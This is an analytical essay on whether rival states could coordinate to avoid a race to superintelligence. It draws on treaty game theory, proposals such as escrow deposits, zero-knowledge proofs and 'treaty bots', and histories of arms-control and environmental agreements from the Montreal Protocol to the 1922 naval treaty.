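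The wider evidence is mixed in the same way. Ostrom (1990) counts two other Turkish coastal fisheries among the cases where problems continued. Ostrom's 1999 review reports that field studies worldwide have found local groups that manage shared resources successfully, sometimes with help from outside authorities, but also overuse that nobody has stopped. Assadi's examples of success include common land in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation water in Spain and the Philippines.

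Barrett notes that local groups like these have a government above them that could intervene, while states do not. Assadi gives the internet as a much larger example of decentralised cooperation, since many separate networks route traffic among themselves although no central body can force them to. But a network that leaves loses its connection to the others, whereas a state that secretly builds a dangerous AI system loses nothing until somebody finds out.

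### Small treaties and shallow ones

The repeated-game condition also assumes that the victims of cheating will carry out their threat to race for ever. But the race hurts them too, so they would soon want to stop. As the FAO study points out, everyone would then have a reason to renegotiate and resume cooperation. A state that expects this has less reason to keep its word.

Barrett, an economist, works out which agreements could hold even when countries are tempted to forgive a cheat. The simplest version of his model has N identical countries. Each one that cooperates gives every country, including itself, a benefit of g, at a cost to itself of c, which is greater than g. A country that cheats for one period must make amends by cooperating for a period while the others do not.

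During that period of punishment, each of the others gets g. If they all forgave the cheat and cooperated again at once, each would get g × N − c. They will carry out the punishment only if they do at least as well that way, so g must be at least g × N − c. This gives the largest number of countries that can sustain full cooperation:

N ≤ 1 + c/g

Self-enforcing treaties tend to have few members or to achieve little beyond what their members would have done anyway. When cooperation is worth a lot, the countries injured by a violation lose too much by suspending cooperation in response, so their threat to do so isn't credible. Suppose that, in a world of 150 countries, each country that cooperates bears a cost and provides a benefit to every country, including itself. If the benefit is 3 and the cost is 4, a self-enforcing treaty can sustain cooperation among at most two countries, although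 full cooperation would make each country better off by 446. If the benefit is 1 and the cost is 149, the treaty can include all 150 countries, but each gains only 1.

Barrett (1994) found the same pattern in earlier models of environmental treaties. The FAO study also simulates rich countries cooperating to pay for conservation. In one extreme case, as many as 71 countries could sustain full cooperation, but it would raise the total welfare of 20 participating countries by only 0.02 units. In another, it would raise the total by 1,823 units, but no more than three countries could sustain it. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, with four members, as a success among treaties with few parties.

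Making states more law-abiding would not solve this. Some scholars argue that countries generally obey the treaties they sign, and others reply that this is because the treaties require so little. When Barrett assumes that every country obeys whatever it has signed, the limit on how many will join hardly changes, because sovereign states can decline to join and still benefit from other countries' restraint. A treaty therefore has to make staying out unattractive, as the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade with countries that had not joined.

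Researchers disagree about how far the result extends beyond these models. Karp and Simon (2012) use a more general method and find conditions under which many countries join even though the gains are large. They argue that the pessimistic consensus came from the particular examples earlier researchers chose. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, let members cooperate partially and find that a small coalition can grow large over time. They also find a trade-off between narrow agreements that are deep and long-lived and broad ones that are shallow and short-lived. Dividing the work between treaties seems to help less. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports that Barrett's result still holds for many countries when there are two agreements instead of one.

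In the model, c is always greater than g, so the limit on the number of states is never below two, and an agreement between two patient states that can observe each other is always possible. This is encouraging for AI, because if only the United States and China could build superintelligence, the number of states would not prevent an agreement. The limit could matter again as the technology became cheaper and more states had to take part.

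The analogy with pollution is imperfect because a single holdout matters far more with AI. A country that keeps polluting spoils a small part of a climate treaty, but one that builds an uncontrollable AI system could make everyone else's restraint pointless. This may also make retaliation more credible, because the other countries may have nothing more to lose by racing too, as in the model by Abraham and colleagues.

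### Deposits and proofs

Several proposals would give countries more incentive to reach agreements and keep them. Assadi reports a suggestion by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries joining an environmental treaty should first place large sums in escrow with a third party, which would return the money only if they complied. Countries rarely volunteer to pay a fine after breaking a treaty, but under this scheme the third party would already hold the money. Assadi thinks the same device could secure a peace treaty.

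The repeated-game example shows how large a deposit might have to be. With the same payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, and detection after four years, a d of 0.8 is slightly too low for the agreement to hold. A deposit worth 4.4 when forfeited, or about a year and a half of the benefits of restraint, would be enough to deter cheating. If the cheat also had a 50% chance of winning for good before detection, the deposit would have to be worth 21, or seven years of those benefits, even with a d of 0.9. No deposit would work if victory before detection was certain.

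Someone also has to hold the money, and a great power might not trust any bank within its rival's reach. Cryptographic escrow services, which use software in place of a trusted bank, already exist. Assadi says they now mostly serve ransomware and other crime, but he thinks they might one day be robust enough for states. Although they could lock up the money, states would still need a trusted way to decide whether a country had broken its promise, because that depends on events outside the software.

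Other cryptographic tools address secrecy. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Assadi gives the example of the United States, which might want to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, but currently can't prove this without giving away information that would help an attacker. A proof that revealed only this fact could remove a cause of miscalculation. Similarly, an AI developer might prove something about a system without handing over the system.

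Such proofs can establish facts about data, but not that the data are complete or describe the real world, so a state could prove many true things about its declared data centres while hiding another. They also cannot reveal a leader's resolve. Assadi suggests that reliable lie detectors might, though today's work badly, or that artificial decision-makers might be easier to read than people. He thinks it is unclear whether technology will favour openness or deception in the long run.

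### Machines that negotiate and enforce

AI assistants could help leaders avoid irrational mistakes. Assadi suggests that the First World War might not have happened if leaders in Germany, Russia and Austria had realised that they were starting a total war. An assistant could work through the likely consequences of a decision and handle a complicated negotiation without anger. Since bargaining well is an advantage, Assadi weakly expects people to develop tools that improve it.

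Fearon's argument limits what AI negotiators could achieve, because it assumes that leaders are already rational. In 1914, German leaders discounted Russia's warnings because they knew Russia had a reason to bluff. Even excellent AI negotiators working for rival states would have the same reasons to mislead each other, and might be better at it.

Assadi takes a more ambitious idea from Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman: "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build jointly to enforce an agreement without further orders. This would address the commitment problem directly, since a state could no longer easily back out. But each side would have to be sure that the other had hidden nothing in the design.

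The Underhanded C Contest, an annual programming competition, suggests how hard that may be. Entrants write malicious software that looks innocent to expert readers. In 2015 the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative on a scenario in which two states inspect each other's warheads. To protect secrets, the inspection software would report only whether an object was similar enough to a real warhead. The winning program could report a match for an object that contained very little nuclear material, so a state could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons that it had kept.

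Assadi uses the contest to show that rivals cannot safely assume they would catch such tricks. The contest is good evidence that a short, readable program can hide a serious flaw, but weaker evidence of how often a flaw would survive years of hostile review by a rival's best engineers. Lennart Heim, whom Assadi cites, notes that the winning trick might have failed in a programming language that allows mathematical proofs of a program's behaviour, but adds that the parties could still misunderstand what a proven program does. A treaty bot that relied on machine learning would probably be harder to check than the contest entries, because its behaviour would depend on trained parameters as well as readable code.

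AI systems might also make agreements by sharing their code. Suppose each of two programs cooperates only if the other's code shows that it will do the same. Cheating then brings no advantage, because each program can respond before either has acted. In the repeated-game formula, this makes k zero, and the condition holds however little the parties care about the future. For this reason, some writers think advanced systems will cooperate almost perfectly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Assadi quotes, expects sufficiently intelligent systems to behave like a single agent even when people try to play them off against each other.

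Assadi doubts that AI systems could secure a bargain by showing each other their code. If future systems resemble today's neural networks, they may find their code no easier to understand or change than we find our brains. He concedes that they might redesign themselves to be more transparent, since this would help them cooperate. Each system would still have to know that the code it was shown was the code the other was running. And for such a deal to bind states, governments would have to give their AI systems the final say over whether to keep it.

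### If rivals wanted the same things

Agreements would matter less if the parties' preferences grew closer. If what is best for each party were also best for all, there would be no collective action problem to solve. A partial version of this appears in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, where the risk of disaster falls as enmity between teams declines.

Assadi considers whether greater wealth could have this effect. People generally value an extra dollar less as they become richer. Suppose that a leader's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Taking over an equally rich neighbour always doubles the leader's wealth, while losing means falling to subsistence. A leader with twice the subsistence level should accept this gamble if the chance of winning is above 50 per cent. At ten times subsistence the chance must be above 77 per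 cent, and at a hundred times, above 87 per cent. The richer both sides are, the wider the range of peaceful bargains they should prefer to a fight.

As Assadi points out, this depends on a fact about human psychology that may not apply to whoever makes decisions in the future. It also assumes that rivals want consumption, but states often want to be stronger than each other, and two rivals cannot both achieve that. A richer world might also give them more to spend on the competition.

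Moral and political preferences might converge too. Some disagreements that look like conflicts of values may be about facts, such as which economic policies work, and better evidence could settle them. If there are objective moral truths, people might come to agree on them as they have on much of physics. Even if there are none, people who reflected carefully on their own values might reach similar conclusions. But Assadi notes that people could reach different conclusions if they used different methods of reflection, or if they applied the same method to different starting values.

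None of these processes has an obvious timetable, and a race to superintelligence might end before they had gone far. Even two governments that both wanted AI to benefit everyone could disagree about who was careful enough to build it, and each might race because it trusted itself more.

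## Where has international coordination held back a harmful competition?

States that distrust each other have sometimes held back together, but their record is hard to interpret because a treaty can look successful when hardly anyone wanted what it bans. In the repeated-game example with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, a state that values next year at 0.9 times this year will keep the agreement only if others detect cheating within six years. If the payoff from cheating were 3.1 instead of 5, the agreement would hold even if detection took 28 years. A treaty is therefore weak evidence that coordination can restrain competition unless its members gave up something they would otherwise have pursued.

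### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, foams and aerosol sprays. They break down high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Limiting them looks like a collective action problem, and a country that acts alone may also lose factories to other countries.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in 1989. At first, rich countries only had to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and freeze their use of halons, a related group of chemicals found in fire extinguishers. In 1990 the members changed the goal to a complete phase-out by 2000, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Tightening the limits was fairly easy because a two-thirds majority can speed up the timetable for any chemical the treaty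 already covers, and the change binds every member.

Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. This removed the incentive to move factories to a non-member, and it made staying out more expensive as more countries joined. Suppose a country saves 2 by continuing to use CFCs, and losing all its trade in the affected goods would cost it 10. If members account for 10 per cent of that trade, the country loses only 1 by staying out, so it does not join. Once they account for more than 20 per cent, it does better to join. The treaty could not take effect until at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so countries that stayed out lost access to a large market early on. The threat was credible because refusing this trade cost members little and benefited their own producers. The OECD describes the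 treaty as the first to use trade measures as part of a comprehensive package for a truly global problem.

China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. Developing countries already had ten extra years to comply, but they would still have had to give up cheap chemicals that rich countries had used for decades. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the fund has approved more than $3 billion of activities, such as converting factories and training staff. By 2009 every country had ratified the treaty, as the WTO notes.

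Each member reports every year how much of the chemicals it has produced, imported and exported. A committee reviews the figures and recommends what to do about countries that miss their targets. In November 2025 the members adopted nine decisions under this procedure, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). In principle, a persistent offender can lose its trading rights under the treaty, but the members usually prefer to help it comply. When Russia said in 1995 that it could not meet its deadline, they restricted its exports of the chemicals, and foreign donors later paid to close the Russian factories that made them.

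Atmospheric scientists discovered the most serious known violation through their own measurements, not through these reports. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, which is used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, although production should have almost stopped by 2010. Measurements from South Korea and Japan then showed that 40 to 60 per cent of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions had fallen back by 2019. The violation had gone unnoticed for about six years, which was tolerable only because making foam with a banned chemical brings no permanent advantage.

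The treaty still has weak points. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, says in its *2025 EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025) that official reviews after the CFC-11 affair identified a range of vulnerabilities in the treaty's institutions. The Ozone Secretariat reports that at a meeting in November 2026, the members could not agree on terms for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. They gave the fund $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The previous three-year budget was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

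Even so, the measured results are impressive. The Ozone Secretariat says that countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of these substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their levels before the ozone hole. It projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, but NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, attributes this to unusual weather. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals had still been at their peak level.

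An exemption in the treaty is now slowing the recovery. Factories may still use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, meaning raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), whose findings these are, estimate in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* that if nothing changes, the emissions will delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years. In 2006, scientists expected ozone-depleting chlorine to return to its pre-1980 level by 2049, but by 2022 they had already moved that date to 2066, according to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone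 Recovery*.

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members agreed in Kigali to cut their use of HFCs by 80 per cent by 2047. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties met their first targets. Twenty-five members had still not ratified the amendment in July 2026.

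Rich countries probably gave up little by joining the original Montreal Protocol. American officials estimated in 1988 that the benefits to the United States would far exceed the costs even if no other country acted, mainly because fewer people would die of skin cancer. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected to sell the substitutes. For countries in this position, cutting CFCs was the best choice whatever others did.

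The substitutes for CFCs were partly a result of the negotiations. DuPont had let its research on them lapse in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and revived it in 1986 as an agreement came closer. Self-interest alone also doesn't explain why China and India joined only after others had offered to pay. The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that trade limits and payments can turn an agreement among willing countries into a worldwide one, but much weaker evidence that great powers will give up something they badly want.

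### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Nuclear weapons are a harder case, because many governments did want them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, treats its members unequally. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had tested a weapon before 1967, so they may keep their arsenals. They must not help others get the bomb, and they promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members renounce nuclear weapons in return for a recognised right to civilian nuclear technology and help in using it. About 190 states have joined, though France and China waited until 1992.

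The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that members without nuclear weapons do not divert material from civilian use. These states declare their nuclear material, and inspectors count it, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. It estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts in 7 to 10 days, but would need one to three months if the plutonium were still in spent reactor fuel.

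These estimates matter because inspectors must detect a violation within the breakout time, the time a party needs to gain a forbidden capability after it breaks or leaves an agreement. The agency aims to discover the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium within one month if the plutonium is separated, and within three if it is in spent fuel. For plutonium metal, even a warning that meets the target might therefore come too late. Keeping such material scarce is safer than relying on inspectors to notice a loss.

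The original safeguards under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty largely covered what states chose to declare. Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s, partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited. The inspectors learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to places that a state has not declared. About 140 states have brought it into force.

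Inspectors detected North Korea's violations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but enforcement failed to stop it from building nuclear weapons. Samples from 1992 showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and has kept its weapons despite years of UN sanctions. Other countries have faced harsher consequences for suspected or proven violations. Iran endured long sanctions, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons.

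Trading civilian nuclear help for restraint has also had perverse effects. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries responded by forming a group to coordinate their export controls, so access to the technology promised in the treaty came to depend on a second agreement about what suppliers would not sell.

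In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Today there are nine: the five recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Kennedy was describing what might happen if efforts at control failed, so his figures are a poor measure of what would have happened without the treaty, but they do show that informed people thought a much wider spread was possible.

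Alliances explain part of the difference. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could rely on American protection, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop working towards a bomb. The superpowers also had their own reasons to support the treaty. Boudreaux and colleagues, as reported in Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of the bomb. They contrast this with the Baruch Plan, an earlier American proposal for international control that the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

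Alliances only partly explain why countries have forgone nuclear weapons. Britain and France built their own bombs despite American protection. Argentina and Brazil, regional rivals with secret nuclear programmes, pulled back from developing weapons even though no superpower had guaranteed either against the other. In 1991 they created a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities, and they later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. New civilian governments, economic trouble and foreign pressure all helped, but their behaviour still fits a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating if it trusts the other to do the same.

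The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably worked in the same way for many states, by reassuring them about their neighbours, while alliances and the threat of sanctions made the bomb less attractive. The treaty required far less of the leading powers. They kept their weapons and together still have about 12,000 warheads, and the limits on the American and Soviet arsenals came from separate treaties. This makes it a better precedent for stopping the spread of dangerous AI to more states than for persuading the United States and China not to build it. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues doubt a comparable AI agreement is likely until the major powers agree on what stability would require and see a benefit in joint restraint.

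### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further, because it allows no member to keep its weapons. It opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans developing, producing, possessing or using chemical weapons, and it requires members to destroy any they have. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned their use in war but not their possession, and it did not stop Iraq from using mustard gas and nerve agents in the 1980s. The convention now has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

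Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their weapons, the factories that made them and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitor the destruction of stockpiles and visit civilian plants, since many ingredients of poison gas also have ordinary uses. The convention restricts trade in some of these chemicals with non-members. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country at short notice, but none has ever done so. A country that did might be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, or might face a similar demand in return.

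Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention, most of them in Russia and the United States. In July 2023, inspectors confirmed that the last of these stockpiles, in the United States, had been destroyed. Few disarmament agreements have removed an entire declared class of weapons. The work finished eleven years after the convention's final deadline, mainly because burning or neutralising poison gas safely was slow and expensive.

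The Chemical Weapons Convention has been less effective against undeclared weapons. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria, then outside the convention, joined within weeks under the threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it had not declared everything. International investigators concluded that Syrian government forces used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018. The United States responded to both attacks with missile strikes, joined by Britain and France after the second. In 2021 the members of the convention suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. The punishment came late and did not remove the government, but Syria had lost most of its known stockpile by then.

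Very small quantities are even harder to control. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, to poison a former Russian spy. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility, and more than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats. Inspectors can watch a state destroy thousands of tonnes of poison, but they have little chance of finding the few grams needed for an assassination. An AI agreement would face a similar problem if a small hidden system could do great harm.

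The United States and Russia, the two largest owners of chemical weapons, might have destroyed most of their stockpiles even without the Chemical Weapons Convention. The US Congress ordered the army to destroy much of its ageing stock in 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature. In 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production and make deep cuts. Gas is often ineffective against troops with masks and protective suits, and both countries had nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Deterrence may also explain why Germany and its main enemies did not gas each other's armies in the Second World War, when most of them had large stocks.

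Chemical weapons were still useful to some states, however. Iraq used them heavily against Iran, which was poorly prepared, and against its own Kurdish citizens, killing perhaps 5,000 people at Halabja in 1988. South Korea reportedly destroyed a stockpile under the convention even though North Korea, which has not joined, probably has thousands of tonnes. American protection surely made that easier. The most reasonable conclusion is that the great powers gave up weapons they no longer valued much, and that the convention made this permanent, verified it and put pressure on smaller states that might still have wanted the weapons.

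### Cloning and heritable gene editing

No worldwide treaty bans cloning a human being or editing a baby's genes in a way that its descendants would inherit. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against reproductive cloning, meaning cloning to produce a child. Negotiations failed because some governments also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the UN General Assembly instead adopted a declaration with no legal force, which 34 countries voted against. A group of European states has binding rules on both cloning and heritable editing, but Britain and Germany, among others, never joined the underlying convention.

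National laws are the main restraint on human reproductive cloning and heritable gene editing. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found policy documents on heritable editing in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. The United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning, though several states ban it. Since 2015 Congress has kept heritable editing out of American clinics by forbidding the drug regulator to consider applications for trials. Scientists also put pressure on one another, since a researcher who breaks the rules risks losing a job, funding and the chance to publish.

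No international body inspects the world's laboratories. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had known something of his plans but had not alerted the public. Other researchers condemned the work as dangerous and unnecessary, his university dismissed him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. China later made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos. The restraint had not prevented the births, but He's punishment made it less tempting for others to follow his example.

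There is still no verified case of a cloned human baby, although a company linked to a religious sect claimed one in 2002 without offering proof. Professional norms may have helped prevent it, but cloning's low success rate would have discouraged most people anyway. Dolly was the only lamb to result from 277 attempts. When Chinese scientists cloned macaque monkeys in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies. Few doctors would accept such odds for a human pregnancy, and a cloned child offers a state no military or economic advantage.

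Heritable editing is of little use to governments at present. Parents at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually avoid doing so by testing embryos and choosing a healthy one. Traits such as intelligence depend on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, and a state that learned to edit them would wait at least twenty years for its first adult beneficiaries, which would give rivals time to notice and respond. A state would therefore gain little more from cheating than from restraint, which is why loose rules with almost no verification have been enough.

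That could change if editing became safe and promised advantages that parents or governments valued. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could safely prevent disease. Its founders said they would not proceed without evidence of safety, but a company can look for a country with permissive laws, and without a treaty other states would have little power to stop it.

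## Where has it failed or come undone?

Governments have found it much harder to agree about weapons that might decide a war than about cloning or gene editing, and some of the agreements they reached did not last.

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its officials were debating how long that would last. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired a committee on how the world might control atomic energy. A group of advisers led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of what became the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

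The advisers rejected a system in which states would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check on them. A reactor built for power also makes plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it further for bombs. Inspectors would therefore have to judge what the owner of a legal plant intended to do with it, and those intentions could change.

Under the plan, an international authority would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. States could still carry out work the advisers thought safe, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine. Violations would be easy to recognise, because any enrichment plant run by a state would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one state seized the plants on its soil, the others would still have theirs and time to respond.

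President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but insisted that violators be punished without fail, and that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto the punishment. The Soviet Union, which expected America's friends to outvote it in almost any UN body, refused to give up its veto. Acheson had opposed the demand. If a great power seized the plants, the others could stop it only by going to war, whatever the voting rules were, so the demand added little security and gave Moscow a good reason to refuse.

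The two sides also disagreed about whether control or disarmament should come first. Baruch wanted to introduce controls in stages, beginning with a survey of uranium deposits, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system worked. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require their destruction within three months, with controls to follow. Each government was asking the other to begin by giving up its main advantage, which was the bomb for the Americans and secrecy for the Soviets. A survey of Soviet mines and factories would also have shown American bombers where to find them.

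In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent the vote had no effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether the plan could have succeeded. Hatz writes that Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe see the years after the war as a rare period when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race and proposals that would normally have seemed naive got a hearing. They attribute the failure to growing Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Barton Bernstein argued that neither the American nor the Soviet government would take the risks the other required. David Holloway, who studied the Soviet side, doubted that Stalin would have given up the bomb under any plan, since he had ordered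 a crash programme to build one in August 1945.

The evidence about Stalin suggests that a deal in 1946 was very unlikely. His spies had also penetrated the American bomb project, so an offer to share atomic knowledge was worth less to him than the Americans supposed. It is harder to rule out that an earlier approach could have worked. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to raise the matter with Stalin before the bomb existed, when neither side would have had to give one up.

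By 1946 the main obstacle was a commitment problem. The United States could have found a reason to keep its bombs after the Soviet Union opened its territory, and the Soviet Union could have sent the inspectors home after the United States destroyed its bombs. Disarming in smaller steps would have helped only up to a point. A state with a few atomic bombs has an enormous advantage over a state with none, so giving up the last few would always have been a large step.

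### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because the weapons seemed unreliable and partly because poorer countries might copy them. This cleared the way for the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) counts 189 parties. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

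Western governments accepted this because they thought the weapons had little military value, so nobody would gain much by cheating. Soviet leaders evidently disagreed. Soon after signing the convention, they expanded their programme under an organisation called Biopreparat, which claimed to do civilian research. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people and prepared diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

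In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, but some experts, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. In the 1990s Meselson led a team that disproved it by mapping where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

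Foreign governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Russia then agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but these stopped within a few years, and foreign inspectors never entered the main military laboratories. Finke notes that the United States still accuses Russia of breaking the convention, while Russia accuses the United States of doing so through laboratories in Ukraine. No member has ever withdrawn, but this is not evidence of compliance, because a state that can cheat in secret has no reason to leave.

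Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had been sure the Americans were hiding a programme too. If their leaders believed the same, the Soviet Union was partly competing with an American programme that had already ended. But the officials who ran the secret Soviet programme had a motive to encourage that belief, so it may have been more an excuse for the programme than a reason for it.

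From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, laboratory visits and investigations of suspected violations, all run by a new organisation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the measures would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. The other governments did not go ahead without the United States, and the convention still has no inspectors.

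The American objection had some force. Laboratories can use the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons, and can grow a large stock of bacteria from a small sample, so those making weapons have little to hide until shortly before they need the stock. If one laboratory in a thousand were making weapons, and inspectors recognised it 90 per cent of the time but wrongly suspected 2 per cent of the innocent ones, inspecting all thousand would produce about 20 false alarms, and a suspected laboratory would still be about 96 per cent likely to be innocent. Supporters of the protocol replied that it did not need to catch every cheat, since it would still have made cheating riskier and more expensive. That seems right for a programme as large as Biopreparat, which would have had to maintain false records at dozens of sites, but less so for a small team in one building.

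Under the convention, other members could not confirm that the Soviet Union was cheating, even after a leak had killed dozens of people. The United States also could not prove to the Soviet Union that it had really ended its own weapons programme.

### The naval treaties

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan planned new battleships that all three would struggle to afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 large American warships, finished or under construction, if the others made similar cuts. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with about 1.67 each for France and Italy. The London treaty of 1930 extended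 similar limits to smaller ships.

| Tonnage limits | Capital ships (1922) | Aircraft carriers (1922) | Heavy cruisers (1930) | Submarines (1930) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 180,000 | 52,700 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 146,800 | 52,700 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 108,400 | 52,700 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | Not accepted | Not accepted |

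Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage in capital ships, which its planners thought they needed to defeat a fleet that had crossed the Pacific. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams to its delegation and learned that Japan would settle for 60 per cent, so Hughes held out for that. In return, Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, a promise that would have made it harder for them to fight a war near Japan.

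The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty stopped most construction of capital ships for ten years and capped new ones at 35,000 tons. It needed no inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build and foreign naval officers could usually learn that one was under construction. But they could not easily tell how much it weighed, and several navies built ships heavier than they admitted.

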